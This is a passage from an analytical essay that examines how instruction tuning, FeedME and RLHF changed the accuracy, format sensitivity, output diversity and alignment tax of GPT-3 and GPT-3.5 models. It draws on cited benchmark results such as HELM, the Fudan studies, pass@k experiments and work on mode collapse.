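When the prompt contained no examples, instruction tuning mattered far more than size. The smallest tuned model beat davinci on both ratings, although davinci was about 500 times as large. One of davinci's summaries ended with a new question, "What is the main idea of the article?"

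With five examples in the prompt, davinci's coherence rating rose from 2.65 to 3.95, close to the 4.15 that text-davinci-002 received without examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model could write fairly coherent summaries when given a few examples. Zhang and colleagues call instruction tuning the key to summarization without examples, and their results support that. But most of the ability to summarize must have come from somewhere else, since the untuned models had it too.

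These results are also less affected by text-davinci-002's new base model. Zhang and colleagues had to infer from the tuned models' names how they were trained, but the two smaller ones appear to be tuned versions of the original GPT-3 models.

The experiment also confirms that examples do more than reveal an ability. The summaries in the second collection, from the BBC, were poor, and raters found only 37% of them faithful to their articles. Given five of them as examples, both models imitated their faults, and the share of faithful summaries fell from 80% to 69% for davinci and from 97% to 77% for text-davinci-002.

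For newer models, tuning seems to matter less. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) tested 19 small models and found that most performed about equally well before and after instruction tuning. The untuned versions were often more faithful to the facts. The exception was Llama 3.2, whose untuned versions included too many details. The paper leaves the reason open, but one possibility is that recent pretraining data contain many more instructions and answers than GPT-3's did, so newer base models need less help to recognize a request.

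### Why HELM's top score is hard to interpret

text-davinci-002 was clearly the most accurate model in HELM. Liang and colleagues compared the models in pairs on each core scenario, and text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons. It came first on all nine question-answering scenarios. Its widest lead there was on TruthfulQA, where it scored 62.0% and the runner-up, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, scored 36.2%. These two were the only large instruction-tuned models in the benchmark. Anthropic's model also came third in accuracy overall, just behind an untuned model ten times its size, so Liang and colleagues credited instruction tuning with a broad set of advantages.

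This conclusion is less certain for text-davinci-002, because its lead over davinci also reflects OpenAI's changes to its base model, and HELM has no core scores for that base. The InstructGPT project offers a cleaner comparison on truthfulness, because its tuned and untuned models shared a base. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, although elsewhere they call the improvement small. Tuning therefore probably explains part of the 62.0%, but how much is unknown.

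text-davinci-002's lead was tiny on some other tests. When models had to answer factual questions from memory, it scored 38.9% and TNLG v2, an untuned model with 530 billion parameters, scored 38.5%. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, it beat an untuned model from the company Cohere by 81.5% to 81.1%. Continuing a text is what base models learn to do, so it makes sense that tuning gave little advantage there.

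HELM also shows how the format of a question can hide what a model knows. OpenBookQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions with four options each. In the joint format, the prompt lists all the options and the model has to choose one. In the separate format, each option gets its own prompt, and the software selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. This favors common phrases, so a calibrated version of the separate format divides by how probable the option is anyway:

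score of an option = p(option after the question) / p(option on its own)

Suppose a model gives "water" a probability of 4% after the question and 2% on its own, and gives "graphite" 1% and 0.1%. The separate format selects water because 4% is higher than 1%, while the calibrated version selects graphite because the question raised its probability tenfold and water's only twofold.

The next table compares the OpenBookQA accuracy, in percent, of Anthropic's tuned model and OPT, an untuned Meta model about as large as GPT-3.

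| Format | OPT | Anthropic's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, calibrated | 58.6 | 55.8 | OPT leads by 2.8 |
| Separate | 44.6 | 44.4 | OPT leads by 0.2 |
| Joint | 30.9 | 69.6 | Anthropic's leads by 38.7 |

OPT had scientific knowledge but could not use it when the question looked like an exam. It scored 58.6% in the calibrated format, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The joint scores alone would suggest that it had almost no such knowledge, because they were close to 25%.

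Format explains only part of the difference. When each model gets the format that suits it best, Anthropic's still leads by 11 points. Listing the options together, which lets a model compare them, raised the Anthropic model's score by about 14 points and lowered OPT's by almost 28. Comparing options may be a real skill that OPT lacked. But HELM has no untuned version of Anthropic's model, so its results can't show whether the skill came from tuning.

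On both TruthfulQA and MMLU, five of the six models in this experiment did worst in the joint format, and only Anthropic's did best in it. text-davinci-002 was not among the six, but HELM's main TruthfulQA scores come from prompts with five examples, which suggests the joint format. Some of text-davinci-002's lead on TruthfulQA may therefore reflect how well it handled exam-style questions.

Small changes in wording could have equally large effects. With one prompt, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on questions about a supplied text, but the score of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, fell from around 60% to 8.5%. BLOOM's weights had not changed, so it had lost none of its ability.

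### Is tuning data too small to add an ability?

Fu and colleagues claimed that tuning only unlocks abilities, mainly because it used so little data. They counted 77,000 instructions in the InstructGPT project, orders of magnitude less than the pretraining data. But they thought code made up enough of the training data to have added complex reasoning.

OpenAI had made a similar argument almost a year earlier in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which describes tuning as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. OpenAI reasoned that tuning could teach the model only a limited amount because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

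The figure of 77,000 includes prompts from all three stages of InstructGPT's training. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 of them, and the model wrote its own responses. The number of prompts is a poor measure of what a model can learn this way. Programs have learned by reinforcement learning to play Go better than any person without using any human games, but they needed a lot of practice. The small amount of compute used to train InstructGPT is therefore a stronger argument than the small number of prompts.

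A small dataset can teach a model a new ability. For example, the rules of an unfamiliar card game fit on one page, and a model that learns to play from that page has gained an ability. Tuning on a small dataset can also change how a model computes its answers, because every training step can adjust all the weights, and OpenAI went through its demonstrations 16 times.

More data does not guarantee new abilities either. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt and worse than the model tuned on 13,000 demonstrations. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The content of the examples mattered more than their number. The public collections consisted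 largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while most customers wanted open-ended writing.

Later projects used even less data. In 2023, LIMA fine-tuned a base model to follow instructions well with just 1,000 examples. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. In 2024, the URIAL method got a base model to follow instructions with a carefully designed prompt and no tuning.

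The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the complexity of the task as

C(T, δ given θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches the score δ on T with the help of θ

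The program can contain a prompt, training examples or weight changes, so its length can be used to compare LIMA and URIAL. If a short program is enough, the model already had most of what the task requires.

The programs were often very short. On GSM8K, the school math problems, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with a minimal prompt. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. A 545-byte program cannot contain much mathematics, so this is strong evidence that the model had learned to solve these problems in pretraining.

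The paper also contains evidence that tuning can add abilities. The best program for the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached 58.4% on GSM8K, and performance only leveled off when programs grew to around 6 gigabytes. After the developers' tuning, the model reached 82.8%, about 24 points more than Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from the base model. Their search may have missed better programs, since nobody can compute the shortest one. The tuning data also included the GSM8K training problems, which may explain part of the gain. Still, under the definition of a reasonable search, this gain looks more like an added ability than anything in the comparisons of the GPT models does.

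Other researchers had already rejected the strong form of the hypothesis because performance on many tasks keeps improving with more tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information a task requires depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes may be enough to reach 72%, while the last few points may require far more. On this view, whether tuning added an ability or made an existing one usable depends on the score chosen, even for one model and one task.

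### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Since 2025, the debate has centered on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method replaces the reward model that predicts human preferences with an automatic check, which gives the language model a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct or its program passes the tests, and 0 if not. It produced large gains in mathematics and programming, and many researchers believed it taught models new ways to reason.

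Yue and colleagues tested this belief with pass@k. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

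In one training run, the share of training problems that the model solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The training had made successful approaches more likely and unusual ones less likely, including some that had solved other problems.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The team read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely got right and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing hardly ever works.

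Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. This is the study's clearest evidence that training after pretraining can add abilities. It is also evidence against a general rule that supervised tuning only makes existing abilities usable, because distillation is supervised tuning on unusually detailed answers.

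*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the main finding on a smaller scale. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt, 78% within 8 attempts and all 29 within 64. The problems were fairly easy, and training took the model from solving them sometimes to solving them reliably.

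The same paper found signs that training can change how a model computes, even if the base model could reach the same answers in enough attempts. In another experiment, the researchers restarted training after it seemed to have leveled off and continued for 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient scoring that ignored answer format. They also identified a small set of internal features that the model needed for arithmetic. Adding these features directly to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning, so the training had done more than strengthen one existing mechanism.

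*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this limit. It argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum (a planned order of training problems) can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. If so, the limit depends on how the model is trained.

Yue and colleagues had restricted their conclusion to the methods of the time, and suggested that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about the much larger training runs that followed.

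This evidence is also only indirect for GPT-3.5. Nobody appears to have published a pass@k comparison of code-davinci-002 with its tuned descendants, and the models are no longer available to test. If OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 roughly as it had trained InstructGPT, reinforcement learning had less chance to add abilities than in the newer experiments. InstructGPT's reward was based on predicted preferences instead of correct answers, and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. When Yue and colleagues added a similar penalty to their own training, accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same, but pass@128 fell sharply.

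## What did RLHF change beyond supervised tuning?

RLHF probably made text-davinci-003 better at following instructions without examples than text-davinci-002, which had only supervised tuning. It also seems to have made answers longer and concentrated the model's probability on a single answer to opinion questions. The best-known early evidence for the widespread belief that RLHF makes a model's outputs repetitive came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had not trained with RLHF.

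### Scores before and after PPO

Ye and colleagues concluded that text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks but worse on sentiment classification (judging whether a review is positive) and semantic matching (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing). In their view, RLHF makes responses more human-like but adds little knowledge useful for the tasks.

Their own tables show RLHF more favorably than this conclusion does. The table below shows scores in percent, first without examples in the prompt and then with three examples. Each score is an average over three prompts.

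| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 92.0 / 87.3 | 91.5 / 85.7 | 91.2 / 88.6 |
| Matching sentences (MRPC) | 72.7 / 72.7 | 70.2 / 68.5 | 73.6 / 70.3 |
| Matching questions (QQP) | 63.0 / 80.3 | 81.0 / 83.0 | 79.2 / 80.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI-m) | 52.6 / 70.3 | 64.3 / 72.1 | 69.0 / 69.0 |
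| Exact answers from a passage (SQuAD1.1) | 65.3 / 76.6 | 42.8 / 77.9 | 27.9 / 63.6 |
| Parts of speech (WSJ) | 71.0 / 79.5 | 75.0 / 83.7 | No usable answers / 77.2 |

On the two semantic matching datasets, with no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 trailed text-davinci-002 by less than three points on MRPC but led by 18 on QQP. On film reviews, it trailed by half a point with no examples, led by two points with one, and trailed by 1.6 points with three. The team tested text-davinci-002 on only 1,000 reviews, so chance alone could move its score by about 1.7 points.

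Text-davinci-003 scored higher than text-davinci-002 on 14 of the 21 datasets when given no examples and on 16 when given three. Some leads were tiny, but others were large. When labeling parts of speech in Chinese text, for instance, text-davinci-003 led by 65.9% to 39.1% with no examples and by 76.9% to 51.8% with three.

On QQP and MNLI-m, adding three examples to the prompt shrank the lead from 18 and 12 points to about two or three, so a better prompt could also have produced much of that improvement. But the gap in the Chinese result stayed at about 25 points. OpenAI may have added relevant data along with PPO, so the comparison can't show that PPO itself was responsible.

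RLHF did not clearly make the model more robust. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) altered test questions in 66 ways. In one test, they added a distracting sentence to each SQuAD1.1 passage and measured how much the model's answer overlapped with the correct one. With three examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 fell from 89.6% to 68.0% and text-davinci-002 from 82.7% to 62.0%, so both lost about 21 points. BERT, an older model fine-tuned for this test, lost 55 points. Many of the paper's scores reappear in the same Fudan group's later paper, so the two are not independent evidence.

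Chen and colleagues also reported that newer models did worse on one kind of altered sentence. The test asks which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. After they swapped the characters' genders, text-davinci-001 scored 48.0%, text-davinci-002 39.0% and text-davinci-003 37.0%. They suggested that the more capable models had lost some careful judgment. But the later Fudan paper gives 52.0%, 61.0% and 63.0% for the same test, each exactly 100 minus the earlier figure. Since each question has two possible answers, this pattern suggests that the first paper used a reversed answer key, which would mean the newer models had improved.

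### Which new behaviors were measured

Fu and colleagues credited RLHF with longer answers, balance on contested topics, refusals of improper requests, and an awareness of the limits of the model's knowledge, but their only evidence was users' impressions.

The SQuAD1.1 scores indirectly support the claim about length. Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 matched the reference answer exactly 42.8% of the time, compared with 65.3% for text-davinci-002. Adding three examples closed the gap, so text-davinci-003 had not become worse at reading. Ye and colleagues explain that gpt-3.5-turbo tends to write full sentences, which often contain the right answer but do not match it word for word. The same tendency would explain text-davinci-003's lower score without examples.

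The claim about knowledge has the weakest support. A model can learn to decline questions about recent events, as ChatGPT did, without being able to judge its knowledge in general. OpenAI's trainers may also have demonstrated such refusals in the dialogues they wrote for supervised training. Fu and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, in which ChatGPT called 3,599 prime while also stating that it equals 59 × 61.

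For balance and refusals, there is a measurement of text-davinci-003, though not of ChatGPT. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option and compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. For each question, they calculated

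similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is how far, in steps along the answer scale, probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four options, and people divide evenly between the first two while a model puts all its probability on the first. Half the probability then has to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.83. Since even such a one-sided model scores 0.83, differences of a few hundredths can matter.

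The opinions in text-davinci-003's answers were less similar to those of political moderates than text-davinci-002's were, with similarity falling from 0.763 to 0.705. It also fell from 0.767 to 0.721 for liberals and from 0.734 to 0.661 for people who called themselves very conservative. The main reason was that text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option. For example, it gave over 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden, although real Democrats were more divided.

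To see whose views these were, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers toward its most common choice. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. Telling the models to answer as members of particular groups improved the match only modestly.

These results make it doubtful that RLHF was enough to produce ChatGPT's balanced answers. text-davinci-003 had been through RLHF too, yet it nearly always favored one option. Refusals were also rare, as low as 1–2% for models tuned on human feedback. The difference might come from ChatGPT's dialogue training or from the format, since a model can present several views in a paragraph but has to pick one letter in a survey.

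Concentrated probability can be useful. If a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, answering "probably" every time is better than answering "yes" four times out of five. Concentration becomes a problem when a researcher uses the model to simulate a population or a writer wants ten different stories.

### How RLHF was blamed for narrow outputs

Three weeks before ChatGPT's launch, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post about this kind of narrowness. Its title originally ended with "due to RLHF". Its author, who writes as Janus, took the term "mode collapse" from image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture, and used it for a language model's strong bias toward particular answers.

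Janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real. The model kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving each token more than 99% probability. When Janus changed the middle of the reply and let the model continue, it usually adapted for a sentence and then returned to almost the same ending, that the matter was up to each individual.

Another test used prompts for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Across a range of prompts, text-davinci-002 gave its most likely number a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.

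Users can make a model's choices more varied by raising a setting called temperature. At temperature T, software replaces each token's probability p with a value proportional to

p^(1/T)

Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and a hundred others have 0.01% each. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.4 reduces the first token's probability to about 88%, and raising it to 1.9 reduces it to about 56%. But a higher temperature raises the probability of nonsensical alternatives as much as sensible ones. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 soon produced gibberish.

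RLHF seemed a natural explanation, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding a good answer, whereas pretraining rewards it for matching the variety in its data. The InstructGPT objective from the first section shows how strong this effect could be. If PPO reached the best possible result for that objective, the probability of a response y would be proportional to

q(y given x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

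where q is the probability under the supervised model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Take two responses that were equally likely before RLHF, with rewards half a point apart. According to the reward model, labelers would prefer the better one only 62% of the time. If β is 0.1, the better response ends up e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a slight preference can still turn into a near-certainty.

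The explanation did not apply to text-davinci-002, because OpenAI had trained it with FeedME, a supervised method. Supervised tuning can also narrow outputs, because the model learns to give answers about as varied as those it was trained on. If the top-rated answers in FeedME resembled each other, a model that imitated them would produce similar outputs. RLHF could still have contributed indirectly if RLHF models wrote some of those answers.

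Janus had also compared text-davinci-002 with davinci instead of its real base, code-davinci-002. A follow-up by researchers at Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), used the right base and added text-davinci-003. It measured narrowness by entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A model that gives equal probability to all 101 integers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of 6.7 bits. If it gives half the probability to 97 and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the entropy falls to 4.3 bits.

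The preference for 97 did not recur in text-davinci-003. Across four prompts, the follow-up did not find that the base model's outputs were consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. But two of these prompts imitated computer sessions, and Janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly evenly distributed random numbers when it simulated a Python session. Text-davinci-002 did collapse on the two conversational prompts.

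The follow-up also weakened one of the original examples. Janus had noticed that text-davinci-002's stories about a lawyer hired by an AI system kept ending with the narrator walking out. In the retest, someone also left in six of the first ten continuations from davinci, the base model, although the researchers used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* suggests that the penalty in RLHF protects variety by keeping the model close to its starting point. This works only if the starting model's outputs are varied. If OpenAI began PPO from text-davinci-002, the penalty would have favored keeping that model's bias toward 97. The bias disappeared, which suggests either that OpenAI started from other weights or that PPO overcame the penalty.

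One commenter on the follow-up objected that the entropy of a single token doesn't capture the sameness that users notice. A model may have many ways to word each sentence and still end every story with a wedding. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 kept returning to the same sentimental verse much more than text-davinci-002 did. This is one heavy user's impression, but the point about measurement is sound. One of the researchers replied that they had tried to compare whole texts using OpenAI's embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, but gave up because similar texts had embeddings that were far apart.

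Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, compared 4,374 whole stories, generated in equal numbers with davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The prompts varied the supposed author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, along with the audience and the type of story. Software grouped stories with similar vocabulary.

The software found clear recurring topics mainly in gpt-3.5-turbo's stories, where characters called Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing regardless of which author the prompt described. It found no coherent topic for most stories by the two older models. One of those models had gone through RLHF and the other had not, so RLHF alone does not explain the repetition.

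Hamilton suspects that OpenAI had aligned gpt-3.5-turbo too heavily. The chat training or a change in model size could also be responsible. Part of the difference may reflect better writing, because software can group stories more easily when they stick to their subject.

Yue and colleagues showed more directly in 2025 that reinforcement learning can narrow what a model produces. In their experiments, it reduced the share of problems that models could solve when given many attempts. But those models were trained on automatically checked answers, so the result may not carry over to training on human preferences.

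### In-context learning and the size of gpt-3.5-turbo

Fu and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT had lost nearly all of its in-context learning ability in exchange for the ability to keep track of a conversation. They based this on their impression that examples in the prompt affected ChatGPT less than they did text-davinci-003. They also thought text-davinci-003 had regained some of the in-context learning that text-davinci-002 had lost, perhaps because OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into the PPO stage, as it had for InstructGPT.

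The scores from Ye and colleagues contradict the strong version of the claim about ChatGPT, at least for gpt-3.5-turbo, its successor in the API. The next table shows how three examples changed the two models' percentage scores.

| Test | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers from a passage (SQuAD1.1) | 42.8 to 77.9 | 27.9 to 63.6 |
| Names in English text (ACE 2005) | 36.9 to 54.1 | 32.7 to 48.5 |
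| Parts of speech in Chinese text | 65.9 to 76.9 | 52.7 to 82.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI-m) | 64.3 to 72.1 | 69.0 to 69.0 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC273) | 62.1 to 62.8 | 66.1 to 58.5 |

gpt-3.5-turbo gained a great deal from examples on the first three tests, where the answer has to follow a particular format. On the last two, which depend more on inference, it gained nothing or got worse. A weaker version of the claim might therefore be true: the chat model could still copy a format but learned less about the task itself. The evidence for this is mixed, since examples raised gpt-3.5-turbo's scores by four and six points on two other datasets of the same kind as MNLI-m.

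gpt-3.5-turbo's weaknesses may instead come from its being a smaller model. Ye and colleagues raise this possibility because it did worse than text-davinci-003 at reading comprehension, labeling parts of speech and extracting relations between names. Its low price is also consistent with a smaller model, but more efficient software or a business decision could also explain the price.

The scores are weak evidence about model size. gpt-3.5-turbo tends to write full sentences, which lowers its reading score, and it beat text-davinci-003 on the Chinese test once the prompt contained examples. Questions about obscure facts would be more informative, because HELM found that knowledge depends strongly on size, but the Fudan study didn't include any. Hamilton lists gpt-3.5-turbo at 175 billion parameters, like the original GPT-3, but this appears to be an assumption based on the family name.

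## Where did tuning lower accuracy?

Tuning lowered the scores of OpenAI's models most clearly in reading comprehension, translation and the classification of product reviews. Scores fell partly because tuned models answered in a different form, and OpenAI reversed much of the loss by mixing ordinary text into RLHF. GPT-4's average exam score was almost the same before and after RLHF, but a 2026 experiment found a large loss on a single task.

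Researchers call such losses an alignment tax, a drop in performance on some tasks that comes with tuning a model to human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid it because a high tax would give developers a reason to keep using more capable, unaligned models.

### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang's team ran GPT-3 and its tuned versions on standard language tests. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. DROP questions require counting or comparing, such as finding the second-largest age group in a city. On both, the score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. The score for French-to-English translation measures similarity to a human translation, and the score for HellaSwag is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The table shows results for the largest models, first without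 examples in the prompt and then with 4 to 15.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

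With no examples in the prompt, the model trained with PPO alone scored almost 21 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD 2.0 and about 15 points below it on both DROP and translation. On RTE, however, which tests whether a statement follows from a passage, accuracy without examples rose from 56.3% for GPT-3 to 70.4% after PPO.

Supervised tuning also lowered accuracy. It accounts for most of the accuracy lost on DROP when the prompt had no examples, if the supervised model in the table resembles the one PPO started from. But the model in the table went through the demonstrations 16 times, while PPO started from a version that had gone through them twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

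### How the pretraining term worked

OpenAI's remedy was to add a third term to the quantity that PPO maximizes. The full objective is

average of [r(x, y) − β · log(p(y given x) / q(y given x))] + γ · average of log p(z)

The part in square brackets is the objective from the first section, which is the reward model's score r minus a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, whose probabilities are q. OpenAI set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the tuned model makes each of them twice as likely as the supervised model did. The penalty is then 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.4 points. If one response scores 1.4 points higher than another, the reward model predicts that labelers would prefer it 80% of the time.

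In the new term, z is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. The logarithm of the passage's probability is negative and gets closer to zero as the model predicts the passage better, so the term rewards the model for remaining good at next-token prediction. γ sets the term's strength, and OpenAI set it to 27.8 for InstructGPT and 0 for the version with PPO alone. OpenAI trained on eight pretraining examples for every practice response.

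With examples in the prompt, the pretraining term brought the SQuAD 2.0 score back to GPT-3's level and recovered about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. The HellaSwag score was higher than before tuning. Without examples, scores recovered less, and DROP regained only about two of the 14 points it had lost. The team used SQuAD and DROP to choose γ, so translation and HellaSwag are fairer tests of the method.

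Strengthening the drift penalty was much less effective. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference. Accuracy on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty probably helped less because it only limits how the model responds to customers' prompts. Those prompts contain little that resembles these tests, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range.

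Even with the extra term, the problem returned with longer training. When the team trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on both tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### code-davinci-002 and its tuned descendants

The Fudan study can be used to look for a similar loss in GPT-3.5. In one of its tests, the model judges whether a laptop review is positive about a particular feature. With three examples in the prompt, Ye and colleagues measured an accuracy of 97.0% for code-davinci-002, 85.4% for text-davinci-002 and 85.9% for text-davinci-003.

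This gap is too large to be a sampling accident. The team tested code-davinci-002 on 100 questions and the tuned models on all 331. If code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 both had a true accuracy of about 88%, their scores would differ by more than about seven points only one time in twenty, and the observed difference is 11.6 points. The team reported only its best prompts, but this probably explains little of the gap, because luck can raise a score less when it is already close to 100%.

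The next table compares the three models on this and four other tests, first without examples and then with three. The review scores are percentages of correct answers. The other scores measure overlap with the correct answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews | 92.9 / 97.0 | 86.4 / 85.4 | 83.8 / 85.9 |
| Restaurant reviews | 94.7 / 98.0 | 91.4 / 92.5 | 89.5 / 92.6 |
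| Reading (SQuAD 2.0) | 83.9 / 92.9 | 69.3 / 84.4 | 65.4 / 88.9 |
| Names (ACE 2005) | 25.1 / 67.5 | 35.5 / 35.7 | 36.9 / 54.1 |
| Names (CoNLL 2003) | 69.0 / 54.5 | 54.7 / 61.6 | 50.5 / 57.7 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that text-davinci-002 was better than its base model at matching sentences and resolving pronouns, but did about the same or worse on other tasks, especially when the prompt included examples. They attribute this to the alignment tax. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, so reinforcement learning cannot have directly caused its losses.

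### Exceptions to text-davinci-002's lead in HELM

HELM did not run code-davinci-002 on its core tests, so it can only show where text-davinci-002 failed to beat older or unrelated models. The clearest case is RAFT, a collection of 11 practical classification tasks. HELM reports 66.7% for text-davinci-002, 67.5% for davinci, and 85.8% for GLM, an untuned model with 130 billion parameters.

They attribute the gap to one task, Systematic Review Inclusion, on which text-davinci-002 scored 40.8% and GLM scored 97.5%. That task explains only part of the gap. If all 11 tasks count equally, matching GLM on it would have raised text-davinci-002's average to 71.9%.

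The 0.8-point deficit of text-davinci-002 against davinci means little by itself. The published percentages are consistent with 40 questions per task, or 440 in total, so the deficit would be only three or four questions. It is more surprising that text-davinci-002 had no advantage here, given how far ahead it was elsewhere. Its accuracy on RAFT also fell to 40.0% when Liang's team altered the texts to test fairness, while the other models' scores hardly changed.

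The other exception is grammar. In BLiMP, a model has to prefer a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one. text-davinci-002 was among the least accurate models on irregular word forms and on quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"). Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have caused this, or that the model had applied regular grammatical rules too broadly. These results don't show which explanation is right, because its base model could have had the same weakness.

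### Do examples in the prompt make the loss worse?

Some of these results fit the common summary that tuning helps when a prompt contains no examples and hurts when it contains some. text-davinci-002 trailed its base model by about 16 points on school math problems with worked examples. In the ACE 2005 test, where models pick out names, both tuned models led the base model by at least 10 points without examples but trailed it by 32 and 13 points with three.

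On CoNLL 2003, which tests the same skill, the pattern was the opposite, and the tuned models trailed with no examples in the prompt but led with three. On SQuAD 2.0, text-davinci-003's deficit shrank from 18.5 points to 4.0 when the prompt contained examples.

InstructGPT does not fit the summary well either, although Ouyang and colleagues write that PPO's losses were particularly common when the prompt included examples. The largest model's losses were greater without examples on all four tests in the first table. They were greater with examples on two other tests, one on answering questions in a conversation and one on resolving pronouns, but the pronoun test had only 104 questions.

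Accuracy therefore probably fell for different reasons on different tests. The three main candidates are a change in answer format, a weaker ability to learn from examples, and forgetting.

### Changed answer format

Tests such as SQuAD and DROP penalize a correct answer for being too long. The overlap score combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced:

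overlap score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44 were second". Precision is 3/7 and recall is 1, so the score is 60%, although the answer is right.

Examples of short answers should help a tuned model that loses points this way, and they often did. InstructGPT trained with the pretraining term scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 on DROP without examples, but only 1.9 points below with them.

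Format cannot explain every loss. On HellaSwag, the software compares the probabilities of ready-made endings, so the model does not write an answer, yet PPO alone still lowered the score by three to four points. Format also seems an unlikely explanation for the loss on laptop reviews, where a one-word answer is enough and the gap grew when the prompt contained examples.

### Weaker learning from examples

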